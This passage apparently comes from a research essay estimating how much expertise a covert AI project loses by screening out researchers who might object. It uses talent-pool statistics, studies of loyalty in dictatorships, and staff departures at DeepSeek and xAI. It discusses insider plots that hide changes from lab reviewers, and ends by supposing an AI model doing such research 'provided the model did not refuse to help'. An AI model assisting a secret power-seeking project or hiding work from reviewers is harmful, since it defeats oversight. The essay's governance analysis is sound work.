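Here z is the cut-off that only a fraction f of people exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the best 150 of 5,000, f is 3%, z is 1.88, and the team averages 2.27 standard deviations above the pool. If screening removes half the pool regardless of skill, the project picks its 150 from 2,500. Then f doubles to 6% and the average falls to 1.99, a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations.

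Screening removes about 75 of the 150 people the project would have chosen, and the project replaces them with people ranked roughly 151st to 300th. The team's average skill falls from that of the 58th-best person in the pool to that of the 118th.

The table gives the loss for other pools and team sizes, with half the pool removed each time.

| Size of pool | 13 people | 150 people | 300 people |
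|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.5 | cannot fill the team |

The loss of expertise stays small as long as the pool of candidates is much larger than the team. It grows quickly once the project needs a large share of the pool, and the project eventually runs out of people. If only 300 people have the necessary skills and screening excludes 60% of them, 120 remain, too few to fill 150 posts at any salary.

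Excluding more of the pool also increases the loss of expertise. If a ban on frontier research left only a tenth of the 5,000 willing to take part, a team of 150 would lose 1.1 standard deviations and a team of 13 about 0.8. The team of 13 would still average 2.3 standard deviations above the original pool's mean, or about the top 1%.

Nobody has measured how much more work people get done in AI research for each extra standard deviation of skill. The results below assume that each one multiplies the amount a person gets done by a fixed number, and that 150 people are drawn from a pool of 5,000 after half of it has been removed.

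| Each standard deviation multiplies output by | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 42% |

If the multiplier is 2, the project can make up the loss by running about a fifth longer, so ten months would become about twelve. If the multiplier is 10, a few people do most of the work, and the average is no longer useful because the result depends on whether those few stay on the project.

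### Whether objectors are the better researchers

The model assumes that willingness to object is unrelated to skill, but the two may be correlated, and even a weak correlation changes the answer. Suppose objectors make up half the pool and are on average half a standard deviation more skilled than the rest. They then make up about three-quarters of the best 150 people, and excluding them lowers the team's skill by 0.6 standard deviations, twice the earlier loss. If they are instead half a standard deviation less skilled, the loss is only 0.1.

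Political scientists study a similar problem in dictatorships and call it the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Berlin's Hertie School describes it as a choice between a fiercely loyal but incompetent officer and a highly skilled one who could become a threat. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who decides how loyal to be, knowing that his loyalty affects whether the ruler survives. Competent people have better prospects if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to be loyal. The ruler may therefore prefer someone mediocre with few other options.

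There is some evidence that people willing to do ugly work are less able. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel used records of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina's regime of 1975 to 1983. Officers who had performed poorly had little hope of promotion in the regular forces, so they took on burdensome secret police work to rescue their careers. Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended the argument in a book on the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), they found that stalled careers drove officers into repression and coups more than ideology did.

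If the same holds in AI, a covert project would attract people whom the leading labs had passed over. The best researchers don't need to rescue a stalled career. Companies compete for them with enormous offers, so they would lose little by turning down a dubious project. But AI engineers have many more possible employers than military officers in a dictatorship did. A state could also attract strong candidates by giving them more chips than any company would, or by appealing to their patriotism, as the Manhattan Project did. So the Argentine pattern probably applies best to Case A, where the project can offer only a share in somebody's private advantage.

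Some theorists expect rulers to choose competence over loyalty when a threat is serious enough. Shih, Zhang and Liu's *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes* models crises that destroy the regime unless a highly skilled deputy deals with them. If the ruler can purge deputies, the ruler always prefers the competent one in such a crisis, even though each success gives that deputy more power to stage a coup. The same reasoning suggests that a Case C project, which fails outright without top talent, would relax its screening before it lowered its technical standards, and so would employ more people who might object. A Case B project can choose from more adequate engineers, so it has less reason to take that risk.

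### People who cannot be replaced

Averages don't account for the possibility that a few particular people are essential. If a project needs five specific people and each has a 40% chance of refusing or failing the screening, the chance of getting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance is much higher if somebody else can also do each job.

| People able to fill each of the five roles | Chance of filling all five |
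|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 95% |

These figures assume that people decide independently, but researchers who have worked together for years often move together. Fortune (2026) reported in January that three members of the founding team at the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI. If the five essential people all followed the same leader, the project would get either all of them or none, and the chance of getting all five would be 60% instead of 8%.

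People become hard to replace mainly through tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced people. In AI training, this includes knowing which warning signs in a run matter and which small experiments will mislead at full scale. Schons and colleagues ran into a version of this when they hired consultancies. Even highly competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior researcher, to specify the outcome and set the direction. A covert project would have little trouble finding people like those at these firms, who can do difficult work once given a goal, but the person who decides what to try may come from Luan's much shorter list.

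In Case A, a person's position can make them as hard to replace as their skill can. The insiders must come from one lab, and perhaps from a post-training group of 30, so excluding half of that group lowers the average expertise of a team of six by about 0.4 standard deviations. A bigger problem for the plotters is that they cannot choose the reviewers whose approval they need. If a lab assigns reviewers at random and requires two approvals, the plotters must either depend on two people they did not select or hide the change from them.

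A small critical group would also be easier for governments to watch. MIRI suggests that states could follow the activities and employment of a significant fraction of the top researchers. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 and kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Several people leaving their jobs without a clear new employer would stand out if only a few hundred mattered, but an inspector could learn very little from the same departures if tens of thousands could do the work.

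### What happened when labs lost key people

Departures from real labs are a rough test of whether a few researchers are irreplaceable. KrASIA reported in April 2026 that at least five key researchers had left DeepSeek since the second half of 2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai. They came from teams working on base models, reasoning, multimodal systems and reading text in images. DeepSeek still released V4 that month, and it was not far behind the best models, so losing these researchers did not stop the company.

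This is weak evidence that nobody there was essential. V4's contributor list marks ten people who had left, so at least some of them had done part of the work before leaving. They had also had time to teach their colleagues and leave their code behind. Five people are about 2% of V4's technical staff, far fewer than the half that screening might remove. Nobody knows whether V4 would have been better or earlier if the five had stayed. The later V4.1-Flash is a cleaner test of their absence, but its post-training included nothing new, so it needed less of the judgement that is lost when a senior researcher leaves.

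The 31 people on every main DeepSeek paper would probably be the hardest group for the company to lose. The Hoover Institution found that by June 2026 their median citation count was about 1,200, compared with 681 for all 356 authors. They may not be more talented, because other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers heavily and these 31 were on all of them. Most of the 31 have stayed, so DeepSeek's experience is little evidence of what would happen if they left.

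xAI lost far more of its core. The Next Web (2026) reported that all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders had gone by 28 March 2026. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February, and Jimmy Ba resigned within 24 hours. By mid-March only two remained, and both left later that month. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Fortune (2026) reported.

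It is unclear whether the departures show that a few people matter enormously, because disappointing results may have caused the departures rather than resulted from them. Ba reportedly left amid tensions over demands to improve the models. SpaceX had also bought xAI on 2 February, and a takeover can both drive out founders and disrupt the work. Founders are also an unusual group, since some of them spend more time managing than building.

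Neither case closely resembles screening, because people who resign have already contributed, while screening excludes people before they can. Departures therefore understate the expertise lost through screening, at least when the lab had already absorbed what the departing people knew.

### How strong each reading is

The best argument that screening for loyalty would sacrifice almost no expertise is that the project needs few people and many are qualified. Case B needs roughly 5 to 44 people who know the secret, and several thousand people have already done similar work at a leading lab. Rejecting half of these candidates lowers the skill of a team of 13 by 0.2 standard deviations, which a month or two of extra time would probably make up for. The consultancies add perhaps a thousand more candidates. Such a project mainly needs engineers, so it can turn away a brilliant researcher whose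 loyalty seems doubtful.

The opposing argument is strongest for Case C. Most of the thousands of people on contributor lists did one part of the work under someone else's direction. DeepSeek credited the key innovations in V3's attention technique to two employees. When knowledge is that concentrated, a project that excludes one person may lose something that ten good engineers could not reconstruct in a year. Intensive screening would also fall hardest on senior researchers, because they see the whole project and so could do the most damage by reporting it.

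The first reading is right for catch-up training, where Arcee's thirteen newcomers are good evidence that a team can manage without any of the field's most famous people. The second is plausible for frontier work, but it rests on the opinions of lab leaders and a few anecdotes. It would help most to know how many people at a leading lab could take over each senior role if its holder left.

Published methods strengthen the first reading, because every detailed technical report turns some tacit knowledge into instructions that more people can follow. Outsiders can also contribute new ideas. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, an amount a university group could afford. But people still learn to predict which ideas will work at full scale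 mostly inside labs with large clusters.

AI labour has a more mixed effect. If agents cut a frontier team from 150 people to 60, the project could fill its posts even in the hard case where only 120 suitable people remain. With a pool of 500 and half of it excluded, the smaller team would reduce the skill loss from 0.5 to about 0.4 standard deviations. But people would still do the choosing and judging, which are the jobs that the fewest people can do well. A smaller team would therefore contain a higher proportion of people who are hard to replace.

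The balance would change if agents could make those judgements too. In the 2025 trial by Schons and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30% and 40% in all 16 attempts, well below the best consultancies. Agents have improved greatly since, but they still do poorly on open-ended research. Scher points out that the number of people worth monitoring stays limited only while humans remain the main drivers of AI research. A project with a model that could direct the research as well as carry it out could screen out nearly everyone and lose little skill, provided the model did not refuse to help.
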